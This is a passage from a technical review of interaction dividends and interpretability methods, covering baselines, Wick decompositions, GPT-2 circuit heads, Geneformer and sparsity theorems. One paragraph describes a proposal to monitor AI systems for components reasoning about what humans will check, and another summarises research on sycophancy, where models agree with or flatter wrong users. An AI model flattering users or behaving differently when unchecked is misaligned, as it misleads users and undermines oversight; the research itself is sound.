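With a baseline of zero, v(S) is 1 for coalitions of one or three bits and 0 for the others. Each single bit has a dividend of 1, and each pair has a dividend of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Subtracting all of these from the output leaves the triple with a dividend of 1 − 3 + 6 = 4.

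We now replace each ablated bit with a random one, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and average the outputs. If at least one bit is random, the parity is as likely to be odd as even, so v(S) = ½ for every coalition except the full set, where it is 1. The dividends are ½ for the empty coalition, ½ for the triple and 0 for everything else.

Both accounts are correct, but they describe different things. The first describes what happens when bits change from 0 to 1. Most people would prefer the second, since any two bits reveal nothing about the parity without the third. The first account also depends more on the input. At (1, 0, 0), replacing the last two bits with zero changes nothing, so the zero baseline gives the first bit a dividend of 1 and all other groups 0, while the random baseline again gives ½ to the empty coalition and ½ to the triple.

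Random replacement isn't better for every function, however. The next table compares the non-zero terms of three functions at the input (1, 1, 1).

| Function of three bits | Dividends, zero baseline | Interaction terms of the damage D, zero baseline | Dividends, random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | triple +1 | singles +1, pairs −1, triple +1 | all eight groups 1/8 |
| OR | singles +1, pairs −1, triple +1 | triple +1 | empty 7/8, singles +1/8, pairs −1/8, triple +1/8 |
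| Parity | singles 1, pairs −2, triple 4 | singles 1, pairs −2, triple 4 | empty ½, triple ½ |

Each baseline gives one of the functions a short list of dividends and the other two a long one. With the random baseline, the dividends of AND and OR have the same magnitude for every non-empty group and differ only in the signs of the pairs. A short list is therefore evidence about the mechanism and the baseline together, and a long list doesn't prove that the mechanism is complicated.

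Mean ablation, which is common in work on attention heads, inserts the average value of the bit, ½, and computes the output once, whereas random replacement computes many outputs and averages them. The function never normally receives ½ as an input, so the result depends on how it behaves there. Suppose one network computes parity with the multilinear polynomial, and another with sin²(πs/2), where s is the sum of the bits. They agree on all eight ordinary inputs. Under mean ablation at (1, 1, 1), the first network has the same dividends as with random replacement. The second has ½ for the empty coalition, −½ for each bit, +1 for each pair and −1 for the triple. The low-order dividends here come entirely from inputs that neither network would normally see.

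### Can one signed score describe a pair?

Aghilar and colleagues use three-way parity to argue against giving each pair of features a single signed score, where positive means synergy and negative means redundancy. They say such a score conflates what a feature contributes regardless of which others are present, what it duplicates, and what it contributes only in combination.

Their theorem concerns a model that exactly computes the parity of three independent fair bits, under random replacement. According to the theorem, one class of indices, which includes Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, gives every pair a score of zero and so erases the interaction. Another class, which includes the Shapley interaction index, spreads the three-way effect over pairs that have no dividend of their own, giving each pair a score of +¼ or −¼ depending on the parity of the input.

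We can test the first half of this claim with the indices' weights. If a triple has a dividend of ½, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap assign zero to its pairs when the highest reported order is 3, but not when it is 2.

| Index | Size of each pair's score, highest order 2 | Size of each pair's score, highest order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/4 |

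The claim that Shapley–Taylor returns zero per pair therefore needs the condition "at order ≥ 3", which the proof states in the relevant step but the abstract omits. The condition matters because a report that goes up to order 3 also includes the triple's score of ½, so it still shows the interaction even though the pair scores are zero. With only pairs and single features, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap spread the effect over the pairs, just as the Shapley index does.

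The weaker point still holds that pair scores alone cannot show whether an effect needs three inputs, as was already familiar from the interaction indices. Aghilar and colleagues themselves describe the theorem as an exact failure in a minimal case, not a universal impossibility. The complete set of dividends is unaffected, although it also assigns one signed number to each group.

Their alternative gives each feature three numbers, based on its marginal contributions in all contexts:

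- uniqueness U, the smallest contribution;
- redundancy R, the solo contribution minus the smallest;
- synergy S, the largest contribution minus the solo one.

U, R and S add up to the largest contribution. In the parity example, Aghilar and colleagues measure contributions as reductions in expected squared error, and each bit gets U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½. They also applied the method to ten heads of GPT-2 small.

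In the three-head game, A contributes 1 alone, 0 when B is present, 4 when C is present and 2 when both are. Its profile is U = 0, R = 1 and S = 3. In the same order, B has 0, 1 and 2, and C has 0, 0 and 4. A's profile is more informative than a single score because A is redundant with B and synergistic with C. But the profiles don't identify which heads interact. If heads 1 and 2 form an AND and heads 3 and 4 form another, every head has the profile 0, 0 and 1, and these numbers stay the same if the heads are paired differently.

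For that reason, Aghilar and colleagues also report two numbers per pair, the largest positive and the largest negative interaction found in any context. For heads 1 and 2 in the example with dividends of −3 and 10, these are 7 and 3, which a single index would have to combine. But both kinds of summary rely on extremes, so one badly measured or unnatural coalition can determine the result.

Their experiment with small trained networks does not separate the two classes of indices. For each index, they divided the total size of their own components by the size of the pair score. The theorem places Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index in different classes, but on three-way parity their ratios were about 412 and 411. For exact parity at any single input, the ratio for the Shapley interaction index should be ½ divided by ¼, or 2. Positive and negative scores from different inputs may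 have cancelled before the division. The triple's dividend for the model's output is +½ at odd inputs and −½ at even ones, so it averages to zero, whereas the reduction in error is ½ at every input. If the scores did cancel, part of the large ratio comes from comparing a signed output with an error that can't cancel, rather than from the limits of pair scores.

### Averages instead of a fixed baseline

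If no single value is a natural stand-in for an absent component, one can build the decomposition around averages. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose two versions. The Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD) explains the output at one input, and the Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD) explains the average output over a distribution of inputs.

The GWPD starts with the average output and adds a term for what is special about each input value, then a term for each pair of values, and so on. Take the function xy at the input x = 5, y = 4, where x and y are independent with averages of 3 and 2. The output is 20, which splits up as follows:

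- 3 × 2 = 6 is the average output;
- (5 − 3) × 2 = 4 belongs to x, with y at its average;
- 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 belongs to y, with x at its average;
- (5 − 3) × (4 − 2) = 4 belongs to the pair.

With a baseline of zero, the pair's dividend would be the whole 20, since the product vanishes when either input is zero.

When the inputs are independent, the GWPD terms are simply the dividends of a game in which random draws replace the ablated inputs. The parity example with random bits was a case of this. The two approaches separate when inputs are correlated, as the outputs of attention heads usually are. The experimenter must then decide whether two ablated inputs should come from the same random example, which preserves their correlation, or from two different ones, which breaks it. For two inputs, the formula of MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*,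 uses both kinds of draw:

f(x₁, x₂) − E₁ − E₂ + 2E₁|₂ − E₁₂

E₁ is the average output over random values of the first input with the second fixed, and E₂ is the reverse. E₁₂ is the average output when both inputs come from the same example, and E₁|₂ is the average when they come from separate examples. If x and y in the product have a covariance of 1, the pair's term falls from 4 to 3 and the average output rises from 6 to 7. The pair's term measures only how much more unusual the pair is than their correlation would suggest.

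The GCPD isolates the effect of that correlation. Its pair term is the difference between the two averages:

K(1, 2) = E₁₂ − E₁|₂

For the product function this is the ordinary covariance. With more inputs, there is a term for each way of dividing the inputs into blocks, where inputs in the same block come from the same example. Three inputs have five such partitions, and the term for all three together is

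2E₁|₂|₃ − E₁₂|₃ − E₁₃|₂ − E₂₃|₁ + E₁₂₃

This is also a Möbius inversion in Rota's general sense, but over partitions instead of subsets. The computation grows faster with the number of inputs, since ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and 115,975 partitions.

Parity shows how the GCPD differs from dividends. If the three bits are independent, the GCPD has no interaction terms, because drawing the bits together or separately makes no difference to the average. If the third bit instead always equals the parity of the first two, any two of the bits are still independent, but the three together always have even parity. The average output is then 0 instead of ½, so the pair terms are 0 and the term for all three is −½. A non-zero GCPD interaction term requires both a function that combines the inputs and data in which those inputs depend on each other.

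MacLeod and colleagues hope to use this to monitor AI systems. They propose measuring the interactions in a model on well-supervised data, then looking for new ones in deployment, for example between components that reason about which outcomes humans will check. Their post does not test this on a network.

Averaging replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. A term can change when the reference prompts change, even if the network and the input stay the same. Each coalition value also becomes an average over many runs. Separate draws combine one head's output on one prompt with another head's output on a different prompt, a state the network may never reach by itself. Applying the method to heads also requires treating the network as a tree, in which each path to the output can receive its own input. For a small group of heads, it may be simpler to compute the dividends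 under two or three baselines and see which keep their sign.

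## Measured interactions among components of trained networks

We chose the interactions in the test functions. In a trained network, interactions come from the architecture and training, and experimenters have measured them for only a few groups of components.

### Why components interact

If each component wrote the same vector into the residual stream regardless of the other components, and the score were a linear function of the final stream, ablating a component would change the score by the same amount no matter which other components were ablated. All dividends above order 1 would then be zero, but transformers meet neither condition.

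Khemais (2026) points out in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* that ablating a head also changes the stream that later heads read, and so what they contribute. It does not change the output of earlier heads or other heads in the same layer, but later layers process the sum of what heads in the same layer write nonlinearly. MLPs apply a nonlinear function, attention heads use one to turn their scores into weights, and the network rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it.

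Rescaling alone can create an interaction. Suppose the score is the part of the stream that points in the answer's direction, divided by the stream's total length. Head A adds 4 units in the answer's direction, head B adds 12 units in an irrelevant direction, and the rest of the network adds 3 units in another irrelevant direction. All three directions are at right angles to each other. The score is 4/5 = 0.8 with only A intact, 0 with only B or neither intact, and 4/13 = 0.31 with both. The pair's dividend is therefore −0.49, although B adds nothing in the answer's direction. Most heads add much less to the stream's length than B does here, so the effect is usually smaller.

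Khemais also derives an exact formula for two components in different layers. Let H(t₁, t₂) be the score after removing a fraction t₁ of the first component's output and a fraction t₂ of the second's, with everything else intact. Then

H(1, 1) − H(1, 0) − H(0, 1) + H(0, 0) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂

The left side is the pair's interaction in the intact network. The right side averages, over all degrees of partial ablation, how much removing a little of one component changes the effect of removing a little of the other.

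Predicting the size of an interaction from this formula requires a limit on how strongly each intervening layer responds to a change in its input. Khemais proves such a limit for a single attention head. The head's response never exceeded it in twelve checks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the version of the limit that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times the measured response, so for now researchers have to measure the size of an interaction directly.

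Khemais measured interactions between layers in five small four-layer transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. These models do not rescale the residual stream before the output, so their logit difference is an exactly linear function of the final stream, and any interaction must arise within the layers. In 1,440 measurements with ablations in two or more layers, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate layers' effects by a median of 0.59 logits.

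### Ten heads of GPT-2 small

The role labels in the complete ten-head table of Aghilar and colleagues agree with those in a known circuit. Wang and colleagues had already worked out what these heads do in that circuit when the model names Mary as the person John gave a drink to.

The model first detects that "John" occurs twice, using two routes. In one, a Duplicate-Token head finds the earlier "John" directly. In the other, a Previous-Token head marks each word with the word before it, and an Induction head uses these marks to find what followed the earlier "John". Four S-Inhibition heads then use the results of both routes to steer the three Name Movers away from the repeated name, so that they copy the other name.

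This account predicts the signs of some interactions. Heads on parallel routes can replace each other, so their interactions should be negative. A head that feeds another should interact positively with it, because each depends on the other.

Aghilar and colleagues give each pair of heads a synergy score and a redundancy score, which are the sizes of its largest positive and largest negative interactions across the 256 contexts that the other eight heads can form. The pair's dividend is its interaction in one of these contexts, so it lies between minus the redundancy score and plus the synergy score. The pair's interaction in the intact network lies in the same range, as do its Shapley and Banzhaf indices, which are averages over the 256 contexts.

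The table gives averages over all pairs with the same roles, and the range that these scores leave for the average dividend.

| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy | Possible average dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | −0.003 to 0.383 |
| Induction and Previous-Token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.282 |
| Duplicate-Token and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.266 |
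| Duplicate-Token and Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | −0.226 to 0 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | −0.039 to 0.200 |
| Name Mover and S-Inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 | −0.166 to 0.203 |
| Two Name Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | −0.165 to 0.272 |

The first four rows fit the circuit. The Induction head feeds the S-Inhibition heads and depends on the Previous-Token head, and both interactions are positive in nearly every context. The Duplicate-Token and Induction heads supply similar information by different routes, and their interaction is never noticeably positive. These results are the most reliable because the sign does not depend on the context or on the choice of index. Noise also makes them more convincing, because the largest of 256 noisy values tends to be too high, which inflates both scores and makes a score of zero harder to get.

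In the last two rows, the sign does depend on the context. Name Movers depend on the S-Inhibition heads, so a redundancy score of 0.166 is surprising. This may be because the ten-head list leaves out the backup heads, which stay intact in every run. If the S-Inhibition heads also steer the backup heads to the right name, a Name Mover has less to add.

In Aghilar and colleagues' averages, synergy exceeds redundancy among both the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition heads. This contradicts their prediction that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, although they report in an appendix that the prediction holds. In the main text, they correctly describe the S-Inhibition heads as mildly synergistic. Heads with the same role can reinforce each other if they act on a third component that responds nonlinearly, just as two equal additions to a logit can raise a probability by unequal amounts.

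Another figure must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The paper reports that the strongest synergy is between the Induction head and one S-Inhibition head, whose synergy score exceeds their redundancy score by 0.193. But the average excess for the four pairs of this type is 0.380, and a maximum cannot be lower than an average. The signs of the role averages seem more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

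### What single heads contribute with and without the others

The solo gains, or dividends of order 1, lie between 0.22 and 0.47 for the four S-Inhibition heads, and are 0.37 and 0.32 for the Induction and Duplicate-Token heads. The three Name Movers have only 0.15, −0.05 and −0.24. These low values make sense if a Name Mover receives little information about which name to copy without the S-Inhibition heads.

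The Name Mover with −0.24 is head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0, counting from zero). It lowers the score by 0.235 when it is the only player intact and raises it by 0.783 in its most favourable coalition. Its synergy of 1.018 is the difference between these two effects, so it exceeds the most the head ever adds to the score.

Head 10.0's score of 1.018 is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions that consist of head 10.0 and at least one other head from the favourable coalition. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as a contribution at the level of pairs, but it also includes interactions among more than two heads. Two or three large pair dividends could produce the same score as one dividend of order 5.

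Head 9.6, another Name Mover, raises the score by 0.153 alone but lowers it by 1.214 in its worst context. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to its known role as a backup or "anti-name-mover". Wang and colleagues, however, list head 9.6 as one of the three ordinary Name Movers and assign the backup and negative roles to other heads. The large negative value recurs across the five samples of prompts but is still unexplained.

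The expanded 26-head game includes the backup heads as players, so some of its coalitions lack them. The largest contribution of head 9.9, a Name Mover, rises from 0.534 in the ten-head game to 2.035 in the expanded game. This increase would be expected if the backup heads had performed much of head 9.9's function in the smaller game.

The larger game also includes two Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of whichever name they give weight to. For pairs of one such head and one S-Inhibition head, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.877 on average. Each Negative Name Mover raises the score when it is the only intact player, by 1.05 and 1.17 respectively, but in their worst contexts they lower it by 2.02 and 1.53. They probably suppress "John" when nothing steers them away from it, which helps, and suppress "Mary" when the S-Inhibition heads are intact, which hurts. A negative interaction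 can therefore mean that one head reverses the effect of another, rather than that the two can replace each other.

The synergy and redundancy scores in the larger game are probably too low. Every context in the ten-head game is also a context in the 26-head game, with all sixteen added heads intact, so a complete search of the larger game on the same prompts would find values at least as extreme. Yet the average synergy between S-Inhibition heads falls from 0.200 to 0.148, and the worst contribution of head 9.6 changes from −1.214 to −1.061. Unless the prompts or baselines differed, the search missed some of the relevant coalitions, as might be expected with 67 million of them. Scores based on extremes are especially sensitive to such gaps because missing a single coalition can change them.

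Synergy exceeds redundancy in 35 of the 45 pairs in the ten-head game and in 204 of the 325 pairs in the larger one. These proportions are weak evidence about the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the circuit's heads for their role in this one task.

### Pairs in larger language models

Khemais looked for interactions on the same task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers of 12 heads. For each of five pairs of names, a search found six heads or MLPs whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when copied from one prompt into another. For the three sets that contained both a head and an MLP, Khemais replaced the outputs of the first head and the first MLP found with zero, separately and then together.

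| Names in the prompt | Difference between joint damage and summed separate damages |
|---|---|
| Mary and John | 12.4% |
| Alice and Bob | 32.7% |
| Sarah and Tom | 6.6% |

The percentages are relative to the sizes of the two separate damages and leave out the sign of the difference. For Sarah and Tom, the joint damage was 0.117 logits less than the sum of the separate damages. The dividends of all coalitions that contain both components therefore add up to +0.117, as in an AND relation. In this pair, the head is in layer 19 and the MLP is in layer 22, so the head can affect what the MLP computes. In the other two pairs, the MLP comes first.

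Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the sign from the two separate damages and found none. Such a rule is unlikely to exist, because the interaction depends on how much of the first component's output reaches the second and how the second responds to it, and the separate damages measure neither. Each of the three results comes from a single prompt and a zero baseline, so they show that interactions of this size occur in a larger model, but not how common they are.

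Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They used prompts to put Gemma-2 into three modes of agreement, motivated by warmth, flattery or conflict avoidance. The three modes use largely the same attention heads, and only the warmth mode also has specialized heads.

For each mode, Jain and colleagues found eight directions in the residual stream that distinguish it from neutral behaviour. Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural change for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. But removing such directions from a sycophantic run had at most 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

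A component that is nearly sufficient alone but hardly necessary is typical of an OR relation. If the flattery directions are one player, everything else that causes flattery is the other, and either alone produces about 98% of the behaviour that both produce together, the pair's dividend is about −0.96. This estimate is rough because the first test measures a change in behaviour and the second a change in next-token probabilities. The removal also affects only the last position, so later layers can still read the instructions that produced the flattery from the prompt. The second player may therefore be the prompt itself rather than a set of backup heads.

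### Three features at a time in a model of cells

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) extended the measurements from pairs to groups of three. The network is Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. The players are features, which are directions in the residual stream that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to identify. Each layer has 4,608 features, 32 of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a known biological process.

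The experiment used eight groups of three features. Each group had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, and the three were usually associated with the same process. Kendiukhov ablated the features in each group in all seven combinations, on 200 cells each, and recorded how much every feature in layer 17 changed. The changes are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

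Combined ablations had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum in an earlier study of 20 feature pairs, and averaged 0.59 of the sum for triples from the same process. Of 5,000 cases in which an ablation noticeably changed a layer 17 feature, the joint effect was larger than the sum in 7 (0.14%) and smaller in 94.1%.

Kendiukhov concludes that features of the same process carry copies of the same information, and that the network has no higher-order logic gates that need several features at once. The test does not support this conclusion, because an AND relation makes the joint damage smaller than the sum of the individual damages, while redundant copies make it larger.

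An idealized calculation shows which dividends the reported ratios imply. Assume that each feature does 1 unit of damage when ablated alone. Two features then do 2 × 0.74 = 1.48 units together, and three do 3 × 0.59 = 1.77. Setting the score with all three ablated to zero gives the following:

- with all three features intact, the score is 1.77;
- with one feature intact, it is 1.77 − 1.48 = 0.29, which is that feature's dividend;
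- with two features intact, it is 1.77 − 1 = 0.77, which leaves a pair dividend of 0.77 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.19;
- the triple's dividend is 1.77 − 3 × 0.29 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.33.

| Three features | Damage from ablating one, two and three | Joint damage relative to sum, pairs and triple | Dividends of order 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 and 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 |
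| OR | 0, 0, 1 | undefined and infinite | 1, −1, 1 |
| Geneformer, idealized | 1, 1.48, 1.77 | 0.74 and 0.59 | 0.29, 0.19, 0.33 |

All three dividends are positive, so the pattern lies between independence and AND and does not resemble OR. The dividends are also positive at every order when calculated from the separate ratios for each of the eight groups. The pair dividends range from 0.07 to 0.37 and the triple dividends from 0.08 to 0.46.

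The choice of layers suggests an explanation. A feature in layer 0 may help to activate a related feature in layer 5, which helps to activate one in layer 11, so ablating the first leaves less of the others to remove. Such a chain would also produce Kendiukhov's finding that the third feature usually added little when the other two were already ablated. This could be called redundancy in the sense that successive layers hold the same information. However, the near absence of cases where the joint damage exceeds the sum is evidence against the features being spare copies that protect the network against the loss of one of them. Repeating the experiment with three features from the same layer would rule out chains, because none could activate another.

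The real dividends may differ considerably from the idealized ones, because ablating different features in a group does unequal damage and Cohen's d can change when the standard deviation changes. More basically, the ratios use absolute values. If one ablation raises a layer 17 feature by 1, another lowers it by 0.5, and the effects add, the joint effect is 0.5 and the sum of the absolute effects is 1.5. The ratio is then 0.33 without any interaction. The joint effect of independent features can therefore be smaller than the sum of their absolute effects but never larger, so some of the 94.1% may reflect opposing effects. Kendiukhov also defines a signed three-way term by inclusion and exclusion, which equals the triple's dividend in this game. Reporting that term for each layer 17 feature would separate interactions from cancellation.

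### Dividends of recorded attention

One can also compute dividends without ablation, by giving each coalition a number that describes what its heads do in the unmodified network. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses joint entropy as this number, based on a theory that treats heads as agents. Entropy measures how varied a set of observations is. For each of 500 school mathematics problems, Bouchaffra recorded the text positions to which each head gave the most weight. The value H(C) is the entropy of the combined records of all heads in C.

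These dividends describe whether heads behave alike, not whether the model's answer depends on them. Two heads can attend to the same words but write different information about them, and two heads that behave quite independently can both be necessary for the right answer.

The published signs also need correcting. For two heads i and j, the Möbius transform gives

m(ij) = H(ij) − H(i) − H(j)

When the value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of their records, the dividend of a pair is H(ij) − H(i) − H(j). This is minus the mutual information, the information the two records share. Bouchaffra states the general Möbius formula correctly but uses H(i) + H(j) − H(ij) for pairs, which has the opposite sign. With the correct sign, a pair's dividend can never be positive, because the joint entropy of two records never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. An AND relation would need a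 positive dividend, so such a game cannot show one between two heads, whatever the heads do.

Bouchaffra reports mutual information of about 6.215 for almost all pairs of heads in the first layer of BERT, an early Google language model, and interprets this as strong redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest entropy that 500 observations can have and occurs when all of them differ. Each record is a whole sequence of positions in a different text, so it is not surprising that nearly all of them differ. If all 500 records of each head are different, the entropies H(i), H(j) and H(ij) all equal ln 500, and so does the mutual information.

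Completely unrelated heads would give the same result. If we shuffled one head's records, so that its record for one problem was paired with the other head's record for another, all 500 combinations would still be different and the estimate would still be 6.215. The few BERT pairs with a value of 6.204 also fit this explanation, because four coincidences among one head's 500 records would lower the estimate by that amount. With 5,000 problems the ceiling would be 8.52, and if the estimates rose with it, this would confirm that they reflect the sample size.

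In GPT-2, the pair values range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. Bouchaffra reports a dividend of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 in the first layer and negative dividends for every other triple, and takes these as evidence of higher-order redundancy. The Möbius formula for a triple is

m(012) = H(0) + H(1) + H(2) − H(01) − H(02) − H(12) + H(012)

The pair values imply that H(0) and H(2) are about 6.2 and H(1) is about 5.4. Each joint entropy includes head 0 or head 2, so it must lie between 6.2 and the ceiling of 6.215. The triple's value is therefore 6.2 + 5.4 + 6.2 − 3 × 6.2 + 6.2 = 5.4, so its sign is reversed as well. The correct signs are positive for single heads, negative for pairs and positive for triples. With a sample this limited, any three heads with sufficiently varied records would produce these signs. Three identical heads would also produce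 them, as would an OR rule.

Bouchaffra also used the dividends to choose which GPT-2 heads to remove. Each head's importance score was its own entropy plus half of its mutual information with each of the other heads in the layer. This approximates the Shapley value but leaves out groups of three or more heads. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0, although random removal sometimes did better when fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed.

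This is some evidence that heads with less varied attention matter less, but it does not confirm the dividends. Consider an idealized layer with eleven heads of entropy 6.2 and one of 5.4, in which every coalition that includes one of the eleven has a joint entropy of 6.2. The exact Shapley values are 0.52 for each of the eleven heads and 0.45 for the twelfth, which ranks last. The published formula, with the wrong sign for pairs, also ranks it last. Correcting the sign gives −27.5 for each of the eleven heads and −24.3 for the twelfth, which then ranks first. The wrong sign and the omission of terms beyond pairs happen to cancel in the ranking. The omission matters because this game has large dividends at every order up to 12, with signs that alternate from one order to the next, and stopping at pairs leaves out most of them.

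## Whether a few dividends account for most of a network's output

A game with ten players has 1,024 dividends. If most of them are large, the list is no easier to read than the table of coalition values it came from, but if only 30 are large, a researcher could examine them one by one. In more than 20 papers, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed the view that trained networks usually have only a few large dividends for a given input. The players in these papers are mostly parts of the input, such as words or image regions, and ablating a word means replacing it with a baseline while leaving the network unchanged. The score is usually the log odds of the right answer.

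### The sparsity theorem

The group's main theoretical result comes from Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. They state three conditions that they consider common in practice, and derive a limit on the number of large dividends. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions S with m players. The conditions are:

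- an order limit: for some M smaller than n, every coalition with more than M players has a dividend of zero;
- rising averages: ū(m) never falls as m grows;
- gradual decline: for some positive number p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

An AND of 100 words would have no effect if any one word were missing, so Ren and colleagues expect well-trained networks to learn few such patterns. For smooth functions, they also derive the order limit from the stronger condition that all derivatives above order M are zero. The dividend of S collects the Taylor terms around the baseline that involve every player in S, all of which have degree at least |S|.

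Rising averages mean that the network's confidence increases, on average, as it receives more of the input. Gradual decline means that this confidence doesn't fall too abruptly when words are missing. With p = 1, half of the words must on average retain at least half of the gain in score. In the three-head game, the averages rise from 0.67 for one head to 2.67 for two and 5 for three. The smallest exponent that works is p = 2, because two heads gain on average four times as much as one.

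The proof starts by linking these averages to the dividends. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A given group of k players lies inside a random coalition of m players with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k), so

ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [(m choose k)/(n choose k)] · A(k)

The sum stops at M because of the order limit. Rising averages imply that ū(m) is at least ū(0) = 0. Gradual decline, applied to one player and m players, implies that ū(m) is at most m^p · ū(1). Every average from ū(n − M) to ū(n) lies between these limits, and all of them depend on the same M unknown sums. Ren and colleagues show that non-zero sums cannot cancel in all of these averages at once. They conclude that each A(k) is at most of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where the correction δ depends on how far the sums cancel.

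The last step turns sums into counts. Call a dividend salient if its absolute value is at least a threshold τ, and let R(k) be the number of salient dividends of order k. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same dividends, so that η(k) is close to zero when positive and negative dividends nearly cancel. Each salient dividend contributes at least τ to the sum of absolute values. Hence

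R(k) ≤ Σ_{|S|=k} |m(S)| / τ = |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

and the right side is of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1) / (τ · |η(k)|).

### How much the conditions exclude

When M is much smaller than n, the order limit alone rules out most dividends. With 100 players and M = 3, at most 166,750 of the roughly 10³⁰ dividends can be non-zero. The other two conditions limit the sums further. The average ū(m) is a polynomial in m of degree at most M, and a low-degree polynomial that stays within the limits at every size cannot have very large coefficients. For a fixed M, δ therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows.

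The experiments with language models, however, use n = 10 and M = 9. The order limit then excludes only the dividend of all ten players together, and the conditions no longer guarantee sparsity. For example, a ten-player game could score 1 if at least one of the first nine players is intact and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.9 with one player intact and 1 with two or more, so the averages rise and p = 1 satisfies gradual decline. No dividend has an order above 9, so the game also meets the order limit, yet it has 511 non-zero dividends, all of size 1. The theorem remains true because p + δ can be as large as 2.15 in this game, but its bound excludes nothing. Ren and colleagues list high-order ORs among the exceptions to sparsity because, they say, these violate the order limit, but this OR satisfies it.

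A sparse game can also violate the conditions. If the score is 1 when three particular players out of ten are intact and 0 otherwise, the game has one non-zero dividend, but ū(1) is 0, so no value of p satisfies gradual decline. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who claim only that their conditions are sufficient.

The conditions also allow large dividends to cancel out. They concern averages over all coalitions of a given size, so they limit only the sum of the dividends at each order. The earlier four-player game with pair dividends of 1, 1, −1 and −1 contributes nothing to these averages, so adding a thousand times this game to another one would leave ū(m) unchanged at every m. The factor η(k) covers such cases by making the bound larger. Ren and colleagues treat values of η(k) well above 1/n as the normal case, and argue that even smaller values leave the count far below the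 maximum unless η(k) is exponentially small. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) later states the bound without a factor for cancellation, giving the number of salient interactions as of the order of n^κ/τ, with κ between 0.9 and 1.2 in experiments.

### Counts in three language models

Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Given each of 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the models predicted the next meaningful word. In each passage of 30 or more words, the researchers treated ten meaningful words as players and left the rest intact. They counted a dividend as salient if it was larger than 5% of the largest dividend for that passage.

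| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with rising averages | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Mean number of salient dividends in these passages | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Mean number in the other passages | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Mean upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

About 3% to 5% of the 1,024 dividends were salient when the averages rose, and about 4% to 8% when they did not. Salient dividends were thus rarer when the averages rose, but fairly few in both cases. Their number varied widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation of 52 exceeds the mean, so some passages must have had far more salient dividends than average. The exponent p was about 0.9 to 1.5.

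Ren and colleagues filtered these passages. They discarded those for which the model predicted a word such as "the", and those for which the ten words together raised the score by less than a threshold of 1 to 3 points, depending on the model. The second filter makes rising averages more likely, because it keeps only passages whose score clearly rises from the fully ablated input to the intact one.

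The comparison with the upper bound is weaker evidence than it looks. If the bound comes from the measured values of A(k) and η(k), it equals the sum of the dividends' absolute values divided by τ. In any list of numbers, from a neural network or not, the number of entries with absolute value above τ can't exceed that ratio.

The group also found that strengths fell off quickly in image classifiers, in networks for three-dimensional shapes and in small networks for tabular data. An exception was a small network that Ren and colleagues trained to judge whether a string of ten binary digits has an odd number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7, so a few missing digits removed nearly all of the average gain in score.

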